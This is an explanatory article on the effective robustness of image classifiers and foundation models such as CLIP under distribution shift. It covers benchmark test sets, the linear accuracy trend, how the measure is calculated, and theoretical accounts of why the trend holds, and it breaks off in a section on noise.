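# Effective robustness of foundation models under distribution shift

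## Distribution shift and the straight-line pattern in model accuracy

Effective robustness measures how well a machine learning model handles data unlike its training data, after accounting for its ordinary accuracy. When many image classifiers are plotted with accuracy on a familiar test set on the horizontal axis and accuracy on a shifted test set on the vertical axis, the points tend to fall close to a straight line. Because of this pattern, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced effective robustness in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. A model's effective robustness is its height above the line. Most image classifiers of the time had almost none. Some of the large pretrained models that appeared around 2021 seemed to have a substantial amount, and researchers have since asked whether the gain is real and whether adapting a model to a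 particular task removes it.

### What distribution shift is

Developers normally test a classifier on labelled examples held back from the same source as its training data. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train or tune a model and the data on which it is tested or used. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) covers several cases, including wildlife monitoring, where a classifier has to identify the species, if any, in photos from camera traps around the world. The model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy is its accuracy on held-out photos from the training distribution. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its accuracy on photos from cameras that contributed nothing to the training set. The task is the same, but camera traps vary markedly in angle, lighting and background, and a model may have come to depend on the backgrounds in its training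 photos.

Taori and colleagues call a shift natural when the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic when someone has edited existing images to test robustness. The best-known synthetic test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption to ordinary photographs, in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects). *RobustART* (2021) lists five levels of severity for them. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and exactly specified. Most deployed systems will face natural shifts, which can't be specified exactly because nobody can list every difference between, for example, two camera sites.

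*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data, generally without human labels and at large scale, that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Its examples included the language models BERT and GPT-3 and OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from images and text together. Developers can apply such a model to a task in several ways. Zero-shot use involves no training on the task's examples. The user supplies a prompt or, for an image classifier like CLIP, the class names. Linear probing freezes the model's internal features and trains only a new last layer. Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and trains all of them on the task's labelled data.

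Pretraining makes the term "in-distribution" (ID) ambiguous, because the model has already learned from data collected elsewhere. Miller and colleagues still use ID to mean the distribution of the task's own training set. A zero-shot model has no such training set, so its score on the reference test, the test set on the horizontal axis (usually ImageNet), is used in place of ID accuracy.

### The image test sets

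Much of the evidence comes from a small group of image collections:

- ImageNet covers 1,000 classes of object. *Tight Clusters Make Specialized Experts* (2025) puts it at 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, and researchers usually treat the validation images as the test set.
- ImageNetV2 is a set of 10,000 new photographs, ten per class. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected them by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.
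- ImageNet-R, which *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced, has 30,000 cartoons, paintings and other artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. The team behind *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) found them through image searches, removed the bad matches by hand, and flipped or rotated sketches where a class fell short.
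- ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 real photographs that a standard network, ResNet-50, got wrong. The selection procedure comes from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019).
- ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's. *ObjectNet*, the paper that introduced it, reports a drop of 40–45% in performance relative to other benchmarks. The set has biases of its own, as *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out, such as a restriction to movable indoor objects.
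- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, such as cat, truck and airplane. Its replications include CIFAR-10.1, a test set of about 2,000 images that grew out of the work of Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, and the later CIFAR-10.2.

### The rebuilt test sets

The straight-line pattern emerged from research on whether models had overfit to standard test sets. By 2018, researchers had spent years choosing and tuning models against the same few test sets, so the models might have overfit to the particular images in them. Recht and colleagues checked by building a second CIFAR-10 test set. The original images came from a larger collection sorted by keyword, so the team could match the new set to the old one keyword by keyword, including the large share of stealth bombers among the airplanes. One author took the role of the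 original student labellers, another reviewed the choices, and nobody ran a classifier on the images until the set was complete.

All 30 models tested lost accuracy. The widely used VGG and ResNet networks fell from about 93% to about 85%, and the best model from 97.1% to 93.0%. Yet the models' ranking hardly changed, and the relation between old and new accuracy was close to linear.

The 2019 study repeated the exercise with ImageNet, using new photographs from the Flickr website and paid crowd workers to check the labels. Accuracy fell by 11.8 percentage points on average. AlexNet, an early deep network, went from 56.5% to 44.0% and kept its place in the ranking, 64th. PNASNet, the most accurate model on the original images, went from 82.9% to 72.2% and slipped to third. The fitted line was

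new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points,

so a model that scored 70% on the old images would score about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model at 80% would score about 68.6%.

The slope helps show whether years of tuning caused the drop. If they had, the newest models' advantage should have shrunk on fresh images, but it grew slightly. Recht and colleagues concluded that tuning was unlikely to be the cause, though they could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount. Chance could not explain the drop either, because sampling error with 10,000 images is about one percentage point in either direction.

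Recht et al. favored the explanation that accuracy dropped on ImageNetV2 because the new images were slightly harder. For each candidate photograph, they recorded a selection frequency, the fraction of crowd workers who selected it as an example of its class. They built ImageNetV2 to match the selection frequencies of the original test set, then made two more test sets with clearer images from the same pool. On the set limited to photographs with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop shrank to 3.2 points. On the set of the ten most frequently selected images per class, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. Across models, the linear fit between original and new accuracy was good for all three sets.

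The matched set should not have been harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) attributed most of the accuracy drop to the matching itself. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured selection frequencies were noisy. The Flickr candidates were probably less clear on the whole than the ImageNet images, so a candidate with a high selection frequency was more likely to have scored well by chance than an ImageNet image with the same score. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

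The corrected accuracies still followed a line, with a slope of about 1.01. Most of the 12-point drop was therefore an artifact of how the images were selected. The new slope removes the evidence that better models lose less accuracy under this shift, but it doesn't support the overfitting explanation either, because gains on the old test set still carry over fully to the new one.

### Looking for models above the line

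If ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift, a gain on a shifted test set may only reflect higher ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues re-examined existing methods for this reason. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and fitted the line relating the two accuracies to 78 standard models, which were trained on ImageNet with no special attention to robustness. The fit was almost perfect on ImageNetV2 and nearly as good on ObjectNet.

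Another 86 models used some robustness method, such as training on distorted images or on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to cause errors. Most of these models stayed on the line on the test sets built by collecting new data. Many resisted synthetic corruptions better, but this only weakly predicted their robustness to natural shifts. The correlation between robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, and for adversarial attacks it was about zero.

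Results on video were more mixed. The shifted test for video uses the worst frame from a run of nearly identical ones. On one such test, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points above the accuracy predicted by the line, but they were usually less accurate on the difficult frames than the same networks with ordinary training.

The main exceptions were models trained on much more data. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes sat 2.1 points above the ImageNetV2 line, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures sat about 1.5 points above it. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images at Google showed no such gain, so quantity alone was not the explanation. Taori and colleagues also cut the ImageNet training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size and, separately, reduced the number of classes. Accuracy fell in both experiments, but the models stayed on the line.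 They suspected that the diversity or quality of the labels mattered, but their experiments did not settle it.

On ImageNet-R the gains were far larger, up to 29.1 points for models with extra training data, and a data-augmentation method without such data reached 11.2. On ImageNet-A the line bends, because models weaker than the ResNet-50 used to filter its images score close to chance, while for stronger models each additional point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. This bend comes from how the test set was made, so robustness claims that rest on ImageNet-A alone warrant caution.

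### The pattern beyond ImageNet

The results above cover only ImageNet and closely related datasets. In 2021 Miller and colleagues trained and tested more than 3,000 models on a much wider range of shifts. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to modern neural networks. They plotted accuracy on the probit scale, which stretches both ends of the 0 to 100% range and makes the trends straighter. The table gives some of their results. R² measures how closely the points follow the line, and 1 is a perfect fit.

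| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, pictures from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

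Within a dataset, changing a model's size, settings, training length or number of training examples moved it along the line and rarely off it. Older methods lay on the same line as deep networks. This finding is stronger than the earlier ones because it makes the pattern hard to attribute to the properties of one family of models.

The straight-line pattern has clear limits, though. In one task, models predict whether a patch of tissue contains breast cancer, and the shifted test data come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The linear fit was also poor for CIFAR-10 images with added random noise (R² = 0.44), but it was close for images with simulated fog (R² = 0.990). A later section covers the theory meant to distinguish shifts where the pattern holds from those where it fails.

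Pretraining moved models off the line on some datasets but not others. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images were more accurate on both tests, but they stayed on the line of models trained from scratch. On the camera-trap photos they formed a separate line. Miller and colleagues guessed that the networks had learned from ImageNet to ignore viewpoint, which would help with a new camera trap but be of little use for satellite images, since these are all taken from overhead. Zero-shot use made more difference. ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without CIFAR-10 training deviated from the usual line and came closer to equal accuracy on the old and new test sets. Two CLIP models were also slightly above the line, and a linear probe on CLIP deviated less than zero-shot use did.

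### What researchers hoped for from pretraining

Bommasani and colleagues, writing from Stanford in the same year, were optimistic. They imagined a model that estimates poverty from satellite pictures. It pretrains on unlabelled images from the whole world, learns the task from labelled examples in Nigeria, and then has to work in Malawi, where labels are scarce. Because pretraining has covered Malawi's landscape too, the model may carry over better than one that has only ever seen Nigeria. They cited CLIP's early results on shifted versions of ImageNet, along with studies in which pretraining had helped with corrupted images, new regions in satellite data and new topics in text. (They used "effective robustness" loosely, for the plain gap between ID and OOD accuracy, which is a different quantity from the height above the line.)

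They named two cases where pretraining might not help. The first is spurious correlation, a pattern that helps prediction on the training data but fails elsewhere. If most cows in the training photos stand on grass, the model learns to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Broad pretraining data may include enough cows on beaches to correct this, or it may introduce new biases. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) later reviewed evidence that supports both possibilities. Pretrained language models can generalise better from the few counterexamples in their task data, and biases from pretraining can persist after fine-tuning.

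The other doubtful case was change over time. Language models in 2021 could not keep up with new facts or usage without retraining, and the problem persists. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports experiments in which language models generalise steadily worse as the time gap between training and test text widens. The decline is greater when models are trained on earlier text and tested on later text than the reverse.

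## How effective robustness is calculated

Taori and colleagues motivated the measure with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while Model B scores 90% and 76%. B has higher OOD accuracy by one point, but it loses 14 points under the shift while A loses only five, so they would call A more robust.

Ranking models by how much accuracy they lose doesn't work either, because weak models have little accuracy to lose. A classifier that guesses at random among 1,000 classes scores about 0.1% on both tests and loses nothing. A fair comparison requires the typical OOD accuracy for a model with a given ID accuracy, which the fitted line provides. If the shifted test were ImageNetV2, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted would predict 68.6% for a model with 80% ID accuracy and 79.7% for a model with 90%. Model A would be 6.4 points above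 its prediction and Model B 3.7 points below.

### The steps

1. Choose the baseline models. For ImageNet, these are usually networks trained only on its standard training set, without a robustness method.
2. Measure each baseline model's accuracy on the reference test and on the shifted test.
3. Transform both accuracies to the logit or probit scale.
4. Fit a straight line to the transformed pairs.
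5. Measure the new model's accuracy on the reference test, read the line's prediction at that point, and convert it back to an ordinary accuracy.
6. Subtract the prediction from the new model's actual OOD accuracy.

For an accuracy x, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the logit is

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

The expression inside the logarithm is the odds of a correct answer. A model with 75% accuracy gets three images right for each one it gets wrong, so its logit is ln 3, or about 1.10. An accuracy of 50% has a logit of zero.

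Fitting the line means finding the slope w and intercept b that minimise the sum, over all baseline models, of

[w · logit(ID accuracy) + b − logit(OOD accuracy)]².

The baseline prediction for a model with ID accuracy x is then

β(x) = σ(w · logit(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ undoes the logit. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f).

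*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* uses the same procedure but replaces the logit with the probit, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. On either scale, the final subtraction uses ordinary accuracies, so the result is in percentage points.

For a zero-shot model, x is its score on the reference test.

### A worked example

In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) fit a line for ImageNet using the baseline accuracies that Taori and colleagues had collected. They averaged each model's accuracy over five shifted tests: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. The line had a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49, with a correlation of 0.99.

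For a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet, the calculation is

0.76 × 1.099 − 1.49 = −0.655, and σ(−0.655) = 0.342.

The line therefore predicts about 34% on the shifted tests. A model that scores 60% there has an effective robustness of about +26 points.

For a model with 85% accuracy on ImageNet, the same calculation gives an expected accuracy of about 46% on the shifted tests. A model that scores 46% on those tests has no effective robustness, even though it beats the baseline at 75% ImageNet accuracy by 12 points. The line predicts this gain from the model's higher ImageNet accuracy.

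The fitted intercept gives a predicted accuracy of about 18% on the shifted tests for a model with 50% accuracy on ImageNet. The slope means that when a baseline model's odds of a correct answer double on ImageNet, its odds on the shifted tests rise by a factor of about 1.7.

Crabbé and colleagues also report accuracies for real models, rounded to whole percentages. The last two columns below show the results of applying their fit to four of these models. ViT-L/14 is a large version of CLIP.

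| Model | ImageNet | Five shifted tests | Line's prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised training on ImageNet | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet pictures with their web titles | 25% | 9% | 9% | 0 |
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 75% | 72% | 34% | +38 |
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 85% | 67% | 46% | +21 |

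The supervised ResNet-50 loses 40 points of accuracy under shift and the CLIP ResNet-50 loses only 16, yet both are on the line. Comparing only the drops in accuracy would make the CLIP model look more robust, even though it is much weaker.

Crabbé and colleagues also compute a simpler measure, the share of ImageNet accuracy that a model keeps on the shifted tests. It led them to similar conclusions about which models were robust. But ordinary accuracy still affects this share, because it changes along the line. The share is 36% for the CLIP ResNet-50, 43% for the supervised ResNet-50, and 54% for a baseline model with 85% ImageNet accuracy.

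### Relative robustness

A model's effective robustness can rise even as its accuracy falls on both ImageNet and the shifted tests. Suppose a baseline network scores 80% on ImageNet and 39.3% on the shifted tests, exactly as the line predicts. A training method meant to improve robustness then lowers these scores to 60% and 30%. The line predicts 23.5% for a model that scores 60% on ImageNet, so the network's effective robustness has risen from zero to +6.5 points.

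Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness. If f′ is a model with some intervention and f is the same model without it, then

τ(f′) = OOD accuracy of f′ − OOD accuracy of f.

In this example, relative robustness is −9.3 points. The adversarially trained networks in the video tests showed the same pattern. On one dataset, the ResNet-50 variants among them averaged +4.3 points of effective robustness and −8.5 points of relative robustness.

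The opposite case is more common. If a better architecture raises a network's accuracy from 75% to 85% on ImageNet and from 34% to 46% on the shifted tests, it has a relative robustness of +12 percentage points and an effective robustness of zero. Anyone who uses the model benefits from the improvement, but it doesn't come from any special resistance to the shift.

Taori and colleagues say a useful robustness intervention should have both effective and relative robustness above zero, but few of those they tested did. One that did was training a ResNet-50 on images with JPEG compression artefacts, which gained 5.4 points of effective robustness and 6.3 of relative robustness on ordinary frames from YouTube videos. Such gains were not consistent across the other natural shifts. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses both measures for models trained on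 few labelled examples, arguing that effective robustness alone is not enough in that setting. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) also notes that a model well above the line can still have low OOD accuracy compared with other models.

Relative robustness depends on the comparison model. Fine-tuning the ViT-L/14 in the table has a relative robustness of −5 points, because the zero-shot version scored 72% and the fine-tuned version 67%, but the fine-tuned model is still 21 points above the line. Zero-shot CLIP has no obvious "same model without the intervention", because its data, training objective and use of text all differ from those of a standard ImageNet classifier. This is one reason discussions of CLIP rely heavily on effective robustness.

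### How the baseline sets the zero

An effective robustness of zero means only that a model performs as the baseline models do, so what zero means depends on the baseline. Taori and colleagues' baseline models were trained only on the standard ImageNet training set, so pretraining on other data can appear as a gain in effective robustness.

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) tests models that answer questions about a text and scores them by how much their answers overlap with the correct ones. It uses a different baseline, fully fine-tuned models, whose effective robustness is about zero overall because the line was fitted to them. These models are already pretrained, so the measure shows whether another way of adapting a pretrained model does better than full fine-tuning. A five-point gain in this setting therefore doesn't mean the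 same thing as a five-point gain over ImageNet models trained from scratch.

The baseline also depends on the data its models were trained on. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits one line to models trained on ImageNet and another to models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned photographs. It may therefore be possible to use several reference tests at once.

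A baseline can be built from many networks or from one network at different stages of training. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* uses 78 networks trained from scratch in its ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNetV2 experiments. For some synthetic shifts, it saves computing time by training a single network and recording its accuracy at successive stages, from the 50th to the 85th pass through the training data. This relies on Miller and colleagues' finding that longer training moves a model along the same line as a change of architecture does. If that finding didn't hold for a particular shift, the line would describe one network's training rather than models in general.

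Baseline models also scatter around the line fitted to them. On ImageNetV2, Taori and colleagues list an effective robustness of +1.01 points for GoogLeNet and −0.87 for a wide version of ResNet-101, though both had standard training. EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate network in their collection, had +1.11 after training with 300 million extra images. A gain of that size in a single model is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The +2.1 for the network trained on 11,000 classes is easier to distinguish.

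### Scale, extrapolation and the ceiling

Besides making the trends straighter, the logit and probit scales keep predicted accuracies between 0 and 100%. On the raw scale, Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNetV2 predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scores below about 18% on ImageNet.

The choice between logit and probit makes little difference within the range of the baseline models, but it matters more beyond that range. For example, a line on the probit scale through the predictions of Crabbé and colleagues' logit fit at 60% and 80% ImageNet accuracy differs from that fit by about a quarter of a point at 75%. At 95%, the logit line predicts 68% on the shifted tests and the probit line 63%, while a straight line through the same two points on the raw scale predicts 51%. A model with 95% ImageNet accuracy that scored 65% on the shifted tests would have an effective robustness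 of −3, +2 or +14 points, depending only on the scale.

The line often has to be extrapolated, because the models of most interest are often more accurate than any baseline model. In Taori and colleagues' collection, the best standard model reached 84.7% on ImageNet and EfficientNet-L2 reached 88.3%. EfficientNet-L2's figure of +1.11 therefore depends on the line continuing for another 3.6 points beyond the data used to fit it. Where the trend clearly bends, as on ImageNet-A, a single line is the wrong baseline, so Taori and colleagues fitted two, one on each side of the bend.

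Near 100% accuracy, effective robustness shrinks for a different reason. If the line predicts 95% on a shifted test, no model can be more than five points above it. A model that is 0.5 above the line on the logit scale scores 62% where the line predicts 50%, a gain of 12 points that removes about a quarter of the errors. Where the line predicts 95%, the same model scores 96.9%, a gain of less than two points that removes more than a third of the errors. Models may therefore differ sizeably on an easy shifted test even when effective robustness is close to zero.

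### Which test images count

Some shifted tests, such as ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, cover only some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the reference test contained all of them, the two accuracies would differ partly because the tests contain different objects. Taori and colleagues therefore calculated ID accuracy on ImageNet images from the matching classes. They also repeated the plots with accuracy on the full ImageNet test on the horizontal axis and found that their conclusions held. The numbers can still change, so effective robustness computed on matching classes is not directly comparable with values from Crabbé and colleagues' fit, which uses accuracy on the full ImageNet test.

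Class matching can also be imperfect. Taori and colleagues found a looser fit on the YouTube frames (r² = 0.83) than on the other video set (0.95), and thought this was probably because the categories did not match ImageNet's well.

Averaging over several shifted tests gives one convenient number, but it can combine changes in opposite directions. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports what happened when a CLIP model of the ViT-B/16 type went from zero-shot use to ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet:

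| Test | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.4% | 81.3% | +13.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9% | 70.6% | +8.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3% | 45.1% | −3.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6% | 65.6% | −12.0 |
| Average of the three shifted tests | 62.6% | 60.4% | −2.2 |

The average suggests a small loss, but a user whose images resemble those in ImageNetV2 would see a large gain, and a user who works with paintings and cartoons would see a large loss.

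Effective robustness also depends on the choice of shifts. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* evaluated 55 pretrained models after fine-tuning on ImageNet. None had more than 1.80 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, yet some had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch. Part of the difference is that a model can gain little effective robustness on a shift where the predicted drop in accuracy is small. Taori and colleagues report that the line predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2 for EfficientNet-L2, and that the actual drop was 7.5. Even with no drop, the network's effective robustness would have been less than nine points. On the five-test average, a baseline model at 75% loses about 41 points, which makes the very large effective robustness of CLIP models possible.

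Accuracy estimates are less precise on smaller test sets. For a model with 65% accuracy, the sampling error is about 0.4 points on ImageNet's test set, one point on the smaller ImageNetV2, and 2.8 points on the video test set, which has only 1,109 images. A two-point gain on the video set could easily be due to chance.

The line is uncertain because a different selection of baseline models would give a slightly different fit. Taori and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by refitting the line to 1,000 random samples of the baseline models, drawn with repeats allowed. They plotted the resulting 95% band together with a 99.5% interval for each model's accuracy. The band is narrow on ImageNetV2, where there are 78 baseline models and the fit is nearly perfect. It widens where baseline models are few or scattered.

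### What the measure leaves out

Effective robustness is computed from average accuracy on a particular shifted test, so good performance on most images can offset failure on a few. A model far above the line may still fail on a rare but important kind of image, or on a whole subgroup. Researchers can build a worst case into the test, as in the video tests, but the measure then covers only that worst case.

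High effective robustness to natural shifts gives no assurance of robustness to adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters the input. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, the zero-shot CLIP model averaged 62.6% on the three shifted tests with unmodified images, but 0.00% when the images were adversarially altered. Its average on the altered images was still 0.00% after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

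Effective robustness also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Two models that classify the same images correctly have the same effective robustness, even if one assigns 99% confidence to its mistakes and the other 55%. That difference could matter more than a few percentage points of accuracy in a system that passes low-confidence cases to a person.

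The measure also can't show where a gain comes from. Taori and colleagues raised this problem for the networks pretrained on Instagram pictures, which did very well on ImageNet-R. Those pictures may have included drawings and other renditions that ImageNet lacks, and at the time they could not find out how many. A model can be the same height above the line whether it has learned to recognise objects in an unfamiliar style or has already seen thousands of examples in that style.

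## Why accuracies fall on a line and when theory says they will not

Effective robustness only makes sense if baseline models fall on a line, and the classical theory of distribution shift gives no reason to expect one. Its guarantees typically have the form

|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ distance between the two distributions.

If the distance is 0.2, a model with 80% ID accuracy could have any OOD accuracy from 60% to 100%. The bound is tight only when the two distributions are nearly identical, and then the two accuracies are nearly equal. But Miller and colleagues point out that real models' OOD accuracy can be far below their ID accuracy and still be highly predictable from it. Researchers have proposed several simplified theoretical models to explain this, which also help identify shifts under which the accuracies should not fall on a line.

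### Two Gaussian classes

Miller and colleagues' own explanation starts with two equally common classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Each example is a point x in d dimensions. Points in the positive class scatter around a mean μ and points in the negative class around −μ, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. The shifted data have a new mean and a new noise level:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

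Here α rescales the distance between the classes and γ rescales the noise. Δ is a random unit vector, and β controls how far the mean moves along it.

A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x, so it is right when y(θ·x) is positive. This quantity has mean θ·μ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. Therefore

ID accuracy = Φ(m), with m = θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ),

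where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The number m is the classifier's normalised margin, the distance of an average example from the decision boundary in standard deviations. Because the probit is the inverse of Φ, the probit of ID accuracy is simply m.

Repeating the calculation with μ′ and σ′ gives

probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · probit(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

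Without the last term, this is a straight line with slope α/γ. The factor θ·Δ / ‖θ‖ is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. A classifier trained only on ID data has no information about Δ, and in high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The cosine is typically about 1/√d. Miller and colleagues' theorem makes this precise: with probability at least 1 − δ,

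|probit(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) · probit(ID accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

Suppose α = 0.8 and γ = 1.25, so the classes move closer together and the noise grows. The slope is then 0.8 / 1.25 = 0.64. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.28, which becomes 0.82 after the shift, or about 79% accuracy. A classifier with 80% ID accuracy would fall to about 70%.

Miller and colleagues simulated the model with 100,000 dimensions, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ of about 0.03. With these values, the random term is typically about 0.05 on the probit scale, or a little over one percentage point for a model with 80% OOD accuracy. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests followed the same line in the simulation, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

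The model explains why training on more examples or with different settings moves real classifiers along the line. These changes affect θ, and therefore the margin, but the slope depends only on the shift. The Gaussian noise also explains why the line appears on a probit scale.

The theorem is much less informative about deep networks. A network's last layer is a linear classifier, but each network computes its own features, and the theorem doesn't ensure that a shift has the same α and γ for all of them. The predicted line also has no intercept, so a model with 50% ID accuracy should keep 50% OOD accuracy, but the lines fitted to ImageNet models have clear intercepts. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical model can't predict which real shifts will produce a line.

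### Difficult images and shared mistakes

Recht and colleagues had earlier proposed a model that does produce an intercept. Each classifier has a skill s, each image has a difficulty t, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − t). Suppose the difficulties on the old test follow a Gaussian with mean h₁ and standard deviation r₁, and those on the new test follow one with h₂ and r₂. Averaging over the images gives

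probit(accuracy on test k) = (s − h_k) / √(1 + r_k²).

Eliminating s leaves a straight line between the two probits, with

slope = √(1 + r₁²) / √(1 + r₂²) and intercept = (h₁ − h₂) / √(1 + r₂²).

If both standard deviations are 1 and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average, the slope is 1 and the intercept is −0.35. A classifier with 90% accuracy falls to 82%, and one with 70% falls to 57%. This fits the explanation that the ImageNetV2 images were slightly harder. However, as Miller and colleagues note, it isn't clear what "difficulty" corresponds to in a photograph. The model also assumes that the same images are hard for every classifier, which needs an explanation.

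Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, replaced this assumption with something measurable. Previous work had found that image classifiers make similar mistakes. If two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made errors independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on 62% of images. Real pairs of ImageNet models are both right or both wrong about 25 percentage points more often than they would be if their errors were independent.

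Mania and Sra measured the share of images that the less accurate model of a pair gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. If errors were independent, this share would be 14% for two models with accuracies of 70% and 80%. Among 66 ImageNet models, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three-quarters of the pairs. The share shrinks as the gap in accuracy grows, so a model rarely misclassifies an image that a much less accurate one gets right.

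If the share is exactly zero for three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the middle model gets right every image that the weakest one does, plus another tenth of the images. The best model adds a further tenth. If the shift makes these two groups of images more or less common by about the same factor, the gaps between the models change in proportion and the three points stay on a line. Changes in the number of images that all three get right, or all three get wrong, only move the points up or down together.

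The shift therefore must not change the frequency of such groups too unevenly. Mania and Sra found that from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, no group's frequency fell by more than 31% or rose by more than 38%, apart from an allowance of less than one percentage point. Suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right every image that a worse one gets right. These limits then keep the middle model within 5.5 points of the line through the other two. If a better model may fail on up to 5% of the images that a worse one gets right, the limit rises to 8.4 points.

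Neither assumption alone is enough to put accuracies on a line. In one of Mania and Sra's examples, three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% make independent errors, and a shift no more uneven than the one to ImageNetV2 changes their accuracies to about 65%, 57% and 83%. In another, the models are perfectly ordered but the shift is unrestricted, and their accuracies become 50%, 90% and 90%.

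This account applies to any classifier, including deep networks, and anyone with the models' predictions can check its assumptions. But real models follow a line much more closely than the account guarantees. On ImageNetV2, the probit line's largest error was only one percentage point. On CIFAR-10.1, some rare groups of images became up to about 2.7 times as common, which makes the general bound nearly useless, but the models still lie very close to a line.

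Mania and Sra also found that two straight segments on the raw scale fit the ImageNetV2 results almost as well as a line on the probit scale (R² of 0.997 against 0.998). The good probit fit therefore doesn't show that the data have the Gaussian structure that the other models assume.

*Monotonic Risk Relations under Distribution Shifts* gives a more general result for a large class of regularised estimators, including many standard methods that penalise large weights. It finds that as the penalty strength or the number of training examples changes, ID and OOD performance follow a monotonic curve, one that never reverses direction. The curve is a straight line only for certain shifts, and different classes of estimators can follow different curves. It is therefore still surprising that nearest-neighbour methods and deep networks shared one line in Miller and colleagues' experiments.

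The largest gap in Mania and Sra's explanation is that they don't know why models make the same mistakes. The cause could be shared training data, similar architectures, or something else.

### How noise can break the line

Miller and colleagues used their Gaussian model to investigate one of the failures, the poor fit for CIFAR-10 images with added random noise. The basic model assumes that the data vary equally in all directions, but real images vary much more in some directions than others. Because of this, noise of equal strength in every direction affects some classifiers far more than others.

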